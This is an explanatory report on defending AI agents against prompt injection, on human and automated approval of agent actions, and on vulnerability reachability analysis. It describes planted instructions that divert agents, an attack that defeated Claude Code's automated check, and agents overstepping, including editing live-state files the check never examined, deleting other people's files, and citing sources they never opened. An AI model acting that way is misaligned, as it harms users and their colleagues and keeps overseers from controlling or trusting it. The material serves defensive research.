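- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes.
- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. TCR@0 therefore counts only tasks completed without help.

The Prudentia agent adds three things to FIDES. The planner knows the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. The planner must explain why it needs a hidden value before opening it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For instance, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

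On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. The approval figures cover only completed tasks, so an agent could lower its figure by failing more often. But the 2.5-point difference in completion rates is too small to explain why Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

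Kolluri and colleagues also tested a browser agent on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to act on the content of a page, whereas an email assistant often must.

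These figures assume that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every malicious one. The second assumption matters more with endorsement. If the user endorses an email with ten jobs and overlooks an eleventh in white text, the software will treat the planted job as trusted, whereas asking about each call would have given the user another chance to notice it. For the email assistant, endorsement suits a short message that the software displays in full, and the designer could still require separate approval for sending.

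### Checking the target separately from the content

To reply to anyone new, an email assistant has to use addresses that the user did not type. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) is a system that distinguishes these addresses by where they appear. When a mail tool returns a message, the sender's address is in a separate field, while planted instructions are usually in the body. The system uses this difference to check an action's destination without judging its content.

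The software collects addresses, account numbers and similar identifiers from the dedicated fields of results from read-only tools. If the agent proposes to send something to a target that the user did not name, the software allows it only if the target is in this collection and does not appear anywhere in free text, such as a message body. The agent can therefore reply to the sender of an invoice, but it cannot send anything to a billing address that appears in the text of a web page.

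This would also block the user's legitimate request to use that address. Fixed rules allow some of these requests, and a language model can reconsider others. Before the agent reads any results, another set of rules removes text that looks like an instruction. The model is not allowed to approve a target found in the removed text. Without this restriction, the model approved a payment to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

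SPILLWAY stopped all 2,847 standard AgentDojo attacks from sending an action to an attacker's target. Agents using it completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 54.0% without a defence. Under attack they completed 47.4%, compared with 41.7% for undefended agents, probably because they no longer saw distracting instructions. The tests used GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models, which are much weaker than current leading models. Some of the removal rules also match the format of AgentDojo's standard attack. But in a test with one of the Qwen models, the target check still stopped every attack with the removal rules and the reconsidering model switched off.

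The target check has a serious gap for email, because anyone who writes to the user puts their own address in the sender field. A stranger's message that asks the assistant to "reply with the latest bank statement" names no address in its text, so the reply would pass the check. A reply to the request from the supplier's stolen account would pass too. Lim and colleagues exclude the content of messages to legitimate recipients from their guarantee. They tested attacks sent from the attacker's own address, but only one of these had worked on the undefended agent, so the fact that SPILLWAY blocked it is weak evidence. The assistant also needs the permitted-flow rule, under which the stranger may not read the bank statement.

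### Comparing prompt defences, fixed rules and human approval

Studies of defences often use different tasks and count success differently. Aljumaily and colleagues compared several kinds on the same 13 tasks and 12 tools in November 2026. They also measured how bad each successful attack was. Each unauthorised action has a severity out of 10:

| Action | Severity |
|---|---|
| Write a file | 3 |
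| Send an email | 5 |
| Delete a file | 7 |
| Post data to a website or run a command | 8 |
| Change a configuration or the setting of industrial equipment | 9 |
| Send confidential data out | 10 |

The harm in one test is the severity of the worst unauthorised action that takes effect, or zero if none does. A defence's harm score is its average harm over all tests. Two defences that let through the same share of attacks can therefore have very different scores.

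In tests with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without a defence. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 55%, and marking the untrusted text as well reduced it to 40%. Marking the text and using a model to detect attacks reduced it to zero. The strongest fixed rules allowed only the actions and arguments needed for the task and prevented confidential data from leaving. With these rules, the model still proposed the attacker's action 84% of the time, but only 8% of attacks succeeded. With a smaller model, the warning made no significant difference, while the detector let through 10% of attacks and the fixed rules 1%.

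The detector did best on the larger model, so these results do not show that fixed rules always stop more attacks. But the attacks did not adapt to the detector, and its performance varied between the two models. All the attacks that passed the fixed rules were meant to make the agent write false information in a report it had permission to write.

The comparison with human approval comes only from a simulation. In the most severe case, an attacker controls the model completely and can try every attack, including repeated requests for approval:

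| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of prompt defences and detector | 100% | 10.00 |
| Human approval without fixed rules | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 7.08 |
| Fixed rules for the task | 23% | 0.69 |
| Fixed rules, with human review of actions after untrusted input | 9% | 0.26 |

The simulated reviewer misses a small share of bad requests and becomes less attentive as requests accumulate, so an attacker who keeps asking eventually succeeds. When human approval was the only defense, refusing all requests after the first reduced the harm from 10.00 to 2.25. The size of these effects depends on assumptions about the reviewer that were not tested on people.

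The low harm score for fixed rules also depends on the severity scale. The remaining attacks all had a severity of 3, so the average was 0.69 (23.1% of 3). But one of the study's tasks is a report on pressure in industrial equipment, and a false reading there could be far more serious than an unwanted file. Rating all the remaining attacks 9 would raise the average to about 2.1. A designer who uses this measure should rate the harm the content could cause as well as the tool that delivers it.

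### Incomplete policies

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison considers this the main worry about CaMeL, because even experienced security specialists find permission rules hard to get right. Aljumaily and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because their strongest rules allowed exactly the actions that their scoring counted as authorised. When they simulated a policy that included each necessary rule with 80% probability, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 60% it rose to 3.21.

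Rules can also contain mistakes. In the same study, a simple version of the argument checks would have let through 18 of 33 attack variants, such as an extra name in a list of recipients or a lookalike web domain. A more careful version would have let through six, and the strongest rules would have let through one.

One response is to derive the policy from each request, as Shavit's intent graphs do. Wang, Li and Tian's AuthGraph also specifies which tool may supply each important argument. When a user asks for a flight and a hotel, the flight number must come from the flight search, so AuthGraph rejects a false one that an attacker plants in a hotel listing. With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks.

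AuthGraph could handle the query about invoice 1042 more conveniently than CaMeL. The user asked for the address on the supplier's contact page, so a plan could authorise an address from that page. But if an attacker had changed the page, the message would go to the attacker. AuthGraph's threat model excludes attacks on the authorised source.

Kairos instead postpones decisions that its policy does not cover. It runs the agent inside a virtual machine and intercepts every file change and network request that leaves it. Suppose a coding agent follows a web guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. The script might be legitimate, so Kairos holds the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and a language model or person discards the script based on this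 evidence. Kairos cannot postpone a request whose answer the agent needs immediately. The language model can also be fooled, but it only decides cases that the policy leaves open.

Some rules concern the order of several actions, such as requiring an email assistant to save a copy of a message before deleting it. These rules are hard to express as a check on one call. CaMeLoT checks them against CaMeL's whole plan before any tool runs. In a security-office scenario, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to show what CaMeL could not express, so the result does not measure how often such problems occur.

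### Labels that are too strict or too lenient

Labels become stricter as data combines. When an assistant summarises the morning's mail, the summary is untrusted and perhaps only the user may read it. If the assistant uses this summary for later work, the restrictions spread to everything it writes. Hidden variables, short answers and endorsement slow this down. A system could also run a detector on a document and mark it as trusted if the detector finds nothing, but Costa and colleagues warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee.

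Labels can also fail to reflect an attacker's influence. Suppose CaMeL's plan is to send Dana "Please pay today" if an email mentions an overdue invoice, and "No action needed" otherwise. The privileged model wrote both messages, so their text is trusted, but whoever wrote the email can choose which one Dana receives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and notes that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a trusted label on a value that depends on an untrusted condition.

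FIDES is similarly limited because its guarantee covers only data that passes directly from one place to another. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing these leaks completely would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads something secret. Most email users can reasonably accept occasional small leaks of this kind, but the designer should not let untrusted text choose between two messages if sending the wrong one would do serious harm.

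### False content in permitted actions

An attack can succeed without causing any forbidden action. If a planted instruction makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, FIDES will deliver it to the right person, because the recipient is trusted, the call was part of the user's request, and the policy allows untrusted text in the message. The policy could also require the text to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary of a stranger's email.

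Even without an attack, an agent can also make a bad decision while following the policy. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner because they were untrusted. The planner saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Only trusted data had influenced the decision, so the policy allowed the password change.

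The designer of the email assistant can have the software show the source of each statement in a draft and require a person to review any draft based on untrusted mail before it is sent. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, such a review reduced by 62% the harm that remained after fixed rules were applied. But a reviewer who sees only the finished draft may be unable to tell that the invoice total is wrong.

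## Approval of critical actions by people and by automated checks

The main reason to ask a person to approve only a few actions is approval fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many requests. Someone who reviews one of the email assistant's drafts a day has time to open the invoice and check the total, but with a hundred requests a day, they will soon approve most of them without looking, including the one that matters. The other actions can run freely or go to an automated check.

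Requesting human approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and shows that a guard that refers more actions to the reviewer can lead to a worse outcome than one that refers fewer. The model involved no human reviewers, so designers can't use it to determine how many requests a real person can handle.

### Which actions Claude Code checks

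Claude Code originally required the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The last column applies the same idea to the email assistant.

| Claude Code action | Treatment | Reason | Email assistant |
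|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Runs | Changes nothing | Reading the inbox |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs | Version control, which stores earlier versions of files, lets the developer review and undo it | Saving a draft |
| Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere | Automated check | May be irreversible or affect other people | Sending, deleting, fetching a page |

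Reading still exposes the model to planted text and private data. The arrangement therefore depends on checking the actions through which data could leave.

When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Users can write rules that always block an action or always require their approval, and these rules still apply in auto mode.

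The middle tier is safe only if version control can undo the edit. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to tidy up simulated company systems, for example by cancelling old jobs or deleting stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command, it directly edited files in the project folder that recorded the live state of those systems. Of its 253 changes, 93 were edits that the check never examined, and 51 of those 93 affected something the user had not authorised.

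If a live system acts on such a file and deletes a colleague's data, version control can restore the file but not the data. The email assistant would have the same problem if another program automatically sent everything in the drafts folder. Saving a draft would then send the email, so it would need the same check as sending.

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox to reduce the number of actions that need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, because a deterministic limit already restricted the harm they could do. An automated check examined the other 720, which a person would otherwise have had to review, and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials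 and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

### What people do with frequent prompts

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The two rates measure different things, since a user may reject a plan because it is a poor solution rather than a dangerous one. The difference still suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual commands.

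Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the protection. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run any Python program.

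*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the action would do. Users who turn off prompts to avoid the trivial ones also get no warning before a serious action.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned a study of whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones, and hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the command never ran.

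The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

A person who approves prompts out of habit adds almost nothing to an automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone.

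The study has important limits. Anthropic commissioned and published the comparison, and it makes the product that did well. The testers were not protecting their own code or a live system, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose mistake could delete customers' data. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was an obvious one, so the study provides little evidence about subtler dangers. Anthropic also does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. If testers who clicked through quickly reached 50 prompts more often than those who read carefully, differences between people could account for part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

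Willison found it entirely believable that auto mode is better than constantly asking the user for approval, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the tasks they gave Claude. The result also depends on a model's grading of the harm. The lower rate in auto mode is consistent with the tester study, but the comparison does not show that auto mode caused it.

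### Fewer prompts and clearer ones

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

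The two percentages are not directly comparable. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among many good ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have been happy to accept an action they hadn't requested, such as buying $12 travel insurance. Still, Yan's result shows that people don't automatically approve everything.

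Reducing the number of prompts did not improve people's decisions in this study. A second group had an automated reviewer that approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. The group blocked 53.9% of those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten may do little to reduce fatigue, which Anthropic's testers showed most clearly after 50 prompts.

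A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups. For the email assistant, "never delete permanently" is a reliable limit because, unlike "ask before deleting", it doesn't postpone the decision.

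According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Even an expert may be unable to judge a request from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, a settings file makes the same command delete the source code and its history.

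The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records what it does. An approver, in this case a language model, compares the effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In tests on 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command called a tool that secretly damaged files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

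Software can show the user an email's recipient, full text and any attachments before sending it, since sending cannot be undone. If the software labels data by source, it can also show where the recipient's address came from.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that approval prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, so software should not turn them into a permanent rule. The assistant also needs to distinguish between reasons for a refusal, since a user who rejects a drafted reply may dislike the wording or may not want to reply at all.

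### How often the automated check is wrong

An automated check can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic has published several error rates for Claude Code's check, and each applies only to the kind of action it was measured on.

| Published | Actions tested | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
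| March 2026 | 52 real "overeager" actions | Missed 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Missed 7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For instance, a user asks it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on their own computer, and it also deletes the team's shared copies. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the 17% figure is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

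The check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The earlier figure of 17% came from a different kind of test, so the difference between 17% and 7% does not measure improvement. Anthropic had seen some of Apollo's attacks before making the changes, but the check also improved on a set that Anthropic had not seen. In a separate prompt-injection test, none of 720 attempts succeeded. In August 2026, however, an outside researcher reported an attack that defeated the check.

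#### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the March error rates apply:

harmless actions blocked = 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40

dangerous actions allowed = 10 × 17% = 1.7

The check blocks about 40 harmless actions and about eight dangerous ones, and lets one or two dangerous ones through. It is right about more than 99% of all actions, but only about one in six of its blocks stops a dangerous action. This is tolerable if a mistaken block only makes the agent try another way. If each block instead alerted a person, most of the alerts would be false, and the person would soon learn to dismiss them.

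The figure of one or two depends on the dangerous actions being similar to Anthropic's 52 cases. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 81% of the unauthorised actions went through, either because the check approved them or because it never examined them. At that rate, eight of the ten would run. Ji and colleagues stress that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately wrote requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear.

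#### Requests that leave the limits unclear

Much of this difficulty comes from the request itself. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three products. The automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experimental files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved this. After the researchers specified that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the check blocked the same action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read.

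Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to every request and tested the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer authorised actions. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user may forget to state one.

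Some mistakes remained even when the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's check rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them. For 15 of these, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Low potential harm is a good reason to let an agent act without asking only if what it changes belongs to the user and not to someone else.

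The email assistant's user can apply this finding by giving specific instructions. "Clear out the old newsletters" doesn't specify which messages count, so the assistant and any check have to infer it. "Delete newsletters from these three senders that are more than a year old" sets a limit that they can apply and that ordinary code could enforce.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes personally

Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review for themselves any changes to production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, adds that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Auto mode has nevertheless become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so many users now rely on the automated check without having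 decided to accept its errors.

The benefit of careful review is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies measured how well an expert examines one planned change to a live database. People in the tester study missed 86% of the dangerous commands, which seems to conflict with the advice, but clicking through prompts during a coding task is a very different job.

Human review is worth the effort when the potential loss is large. In the worked example, 1.7 dangerous actions get through on average. If each would cost $100 to repair, the expected loss is $170, which would not justify having a person review 10,000 actions. But at $1 million each, the expected loss is $1.7 million, far more than the cost of a day of an expert's time.

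A developer can follow the advice without bringing back constant prompts by always requiring approval for commands that change the live system and leaving the other commands to the automated check. The reviewer should see what the change will affect and whether it is reversible, and should have time to refuse it.

Similarly, the email assistant's user can confirm each message before the assistant sends it. Permanent deletion is rarely urgent, so the designer can leave it out of the assistant's tools and let the user do it by hand. A user who sends three replies a day then has only three messages to approve, few enough to read each one in full.

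## Judging that a known weakness cannot be reached

Suppose the email assistant's software includes a library, a package of ready-made code, that can decode images. The library has a known flaw that lets a malformed image run an attacker's code. None of the assistant's five tools is meant to open images, so the flaw may be harmless there. A designer who can show that it is harmless can postpone the repair and do more urgent work first, but a mistake would let a stranger take over the assistant by emailing it a picture.

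Developers often have to judge whether a known flaw can be reached, because most programs contain many libraries. Scanners compare these libraries with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of publicly disclosed flaws and raise an alert for every affected version, usually without checking whether the program uses the flawed part. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, examined 113 such alerts by hand in 16 open-source projects and confirmed only nine. Ten of the false alarms came from one large Ruby library. Almost all of these concerned web attacks, and the project never loaded the flawed parts. The team chose projects with fewer than 20 alerts each, so the proportion could be different in larger programs.

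### Recording that a flaw is harmless

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a standard way for a supplier to state whether a known flaw affects a product. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A supplier that chooses "not affected" can add one of five justifications, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines in *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022). The second example below comes from CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), and the others come from the definitions.

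| Justification | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the library | A product written in Python and Elixir contains no Java, so a flaw in the Java library Log4j cannot affect it |
| Vulnerable code not present | The library is there, but the flawed part is not | The supplier removed the flawed part of Log4j before shipping |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the flawed code | A program uses the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, which never involves the code with the Heartbleed flaw |
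| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code may run, but an attacker cannot influence it in a way that triggers the flaw | A logging function runs only during installation or after a hardware fault |
| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker could influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | A device's firewall blocks the network port that the attack needs, and the user cannot change the firewall |

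The first two justifications are the easiest to check because they depend only on what the product contains. To check the third, which would apply to the assistant's image library, an inspector has to know every way the program can run. CISA warns against assuming the program will follow only one path, because an attacker may be able to divert it onto another.

A VEX statement is the supplier's own claim, and users need not accept it. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the VEX format communicates a judgement but does not verify it. CISA's definitions also exclude attacks that combine the known flaw with future or unknown ones, so a supplier may write "cannot be controlled by adversary" even if an attacker could trigger the flaw by first exploiting a different one.

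### How reachability analysis works

Reachability analysis looks for a route through a program to its flawed code. It resembles the tracing of paths through an agent's tools, but it follows the functions in the program's code:

1. The analyst identifies the function that contains the flaw.
2. Software builds a call graph, a map with an arrow from each function to every function it calls.
3. The analyst chooses the entry points, where the program starts or receives requests.
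4. The software follows the arrows from the entry points and reports whether any route leads to the flawed function.

A simplified call graph for the email assistant might look like this:

```
main --> read_inbox --> parse_message --> decode_text
main --> save_draft --> format_message

open_attachment --> decode_image   (flawed)
```

No arrow connects `main` to `open_attachment`, so the software would report that `decode_image` is unreachable.

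This filter can remove many false alarms. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the alerts about functions that the projects used, 42 of the 113 remained, including all nine real ones. They also automated the check for 12 projects in the Go programming language, where it reduced 121 alerts to 31. The check is easier to automate for Go because the language's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a form that software can read. For most other languages, a person has to identify these functions from a written description.

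An attack may be impossible even when a program has a route to the flawed function. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for an application to be affected. An attacker must control a path from the application's attack surface to the flawed code, and the program must be able to enter the state that triggers the flaw. The database program MongoDB, for example, includes an old version of the Brotli compression library with a known flaw. Its default settings list only three other compression methods for network messages, so Barsch and colleagues classify MongoDB as not affected. This judgement depends on that setting, which an administrator should confirm on the servers in use.

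### How "unreachable" verdicts go wrong

The share of alerts that reachability analysis removes varies between programs. In the Go test by Zhou and colleagues, it was 74% overall but 90% for the monitoring program Prometheus, so a developer cannot apply the average to a particular program. The method in *CAPE* (2026) treats a flaw as not exploitable if the call graph shows no route to it, which is safe only if the graph is complete.

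*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) compared tools with the judgement of human experts, who examined 75 cases in which a popular open-source project used a library with a known flaw. They judged that 22 of the projects were affected and 53 were not, including 38 where the program could not reach the flawed code. All the cases came from proposed code changes that mentioned a CVE, so they are not a random sample of scanner alerts.

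On the 30 Go cases, a scanner called OSV-Scanner flagged 29 when it only matched versions, including all seven affected projects. With reachability analysis switched on, it flagged 21, dropping seven false alarms but also missing one of the affected projects. A second tool, govulncheck, could analyse only 19 of the 30 projects because it needs a project to build successfully. If a tool fails to finish, the lack of a warning is not evidence that the project is safe.

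Analysis can miss a route when the program chooses which function to call while it is running. Suppose the email assistant's `parse_message` function looks up each attachment's type in a table to find the function to call, and the table lists `open_attachment` for images. No line of code calls `open_attachment` by name, so the call graph may not show that `parse_message` can call it. A stranger can still trigger the call by emailing an image.

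Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured such errors by running two small Python programs and recording which functions ran. They built the call graphs with Joern, a widely used tool. In one test case, Joern missed a call made through a table.

| Program | Functions classified as unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 of 134 | 113 |
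| Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains | 24 of 98 | 19 |

A few missing arrows caused many of these errors. In asciinema, adding four arrows connected 50 of the 113 functions. Three of the four linked the commands that users type, such as "record", to the code that carries them out. A scanner had also found six possible security flaws in the two programs. The analysis had cleared five of them, but all five were in functions that ran.

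People miss routes too. Earlier researchers had drawn call graphs for these programs by hand, spending about ten hours per project on average. Their graph of asciinema had no route to 66 of the 123 functions, but 57 of those 66 ran. Some of the missing calls may be of kinds the researchers never meant to include.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose these programs because the automatic and handmade graphs disagreed, so the error rates are probably higher than usual. Running a program also can't prove that a function is unreachable, because a function that does not run during a test may still run under other conditions. It can only show that a function is reachable.

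One remedy is to report "unknown" instead of "unreachable" when the graph looks incomplete, so that the alert stays open. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that checks for warning signs around the function, such as a name that marks it as private. It changed the verdict for 62 of the 113 wrongly cleared functions in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but for none of the five security findings. The rule checked only around the function, and some of the missing arrows were several calls away.

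### Using AI agents to judge reachability

An AI agent can read both the program and the description of the flaw, so it can consider settings that a call graph leaves out. In the test by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave the correct status in 89.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88.4%. The difference in their mistakes matters more than their overall scores. GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the affected projects, so a developer who used its answers to close alerts would have left those problems in place. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 12% but raised more false alarms.

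Barsch and colleagues found newer models much less reliable on 54 cases, a third of which involved libraries with no known flaw. Working alone, the models scored between 0.556 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 0.667 (Qwen 3.8) on balanced accuracy, which gives each class of case equal weight. In the other test, every library had a known flaw, which helps explain its higher scores. The models often hedged or reported a flaw that did not exist. Some agents also cited sources they had never opened, or wrote a demonstration that imitated a successful attack without triggering the flaw.

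To catch such errors, Barsch and colleagues recorded everything the first agent did and had other models compare its claims with the record. Qwen 3.8's score rose to 0.819 with feedback from a panel of four such judges. When an agent answers "not affected", a reviewer can use the record to check whether it searched carefully or stopped early, which can't be determined from the answer alone.

### How exposure sets the deadline for a repair

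Even a reachable flaw does not always need an immediate repair. CISA sets priorities with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that uses a short series of questions about each flaw. The tree that CISA (2022) published had five inputs:

- whether attackers were already using the flaw
- how much control it gave them
- whether they could automate the attack
- how important the affected system was to the organisation's work
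- how an attack could affect the public's well-being

"Track" is the least urgent of the four outcomes in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. A flaw in this category needs no action for now, but the organisation keeps watching it.

Whether outsiders could reach the system was not a separate input in 2022. It became one in June 2026, when CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. A system counts as exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network. The new tree also uses CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. These are the deadlines in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

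| In the KEV catalogue? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | System not exposed | System exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
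| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

If a flaw is not in CISA's catalogue but attackers could automate its use and gain total control, an agency has three days to repair an exposed system and 60 days to repair an unexposed one. If attackers are already using such a flaw, the deadline is three days for both. CISA does not treat an unexposed system as unreachable, and an attacker already inside the network may be able to reach it.

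The KEV catalogue records past attacks, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Both concern attackers' behaviour in general, so neither can show whether an attacker can reach a flaw in a particular program.

An agent's exposure is easy to misjudge. The email assistant might run on a computer that accepts no connections from the internet, yet it processes whatever strangers send to the inbox. An administrator who looked only at network connections would classify the computer as unexposed and allow more time to fix the image library, even though an attacker could reach the flaw with one email.

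### Flaws that an agent's input can reach

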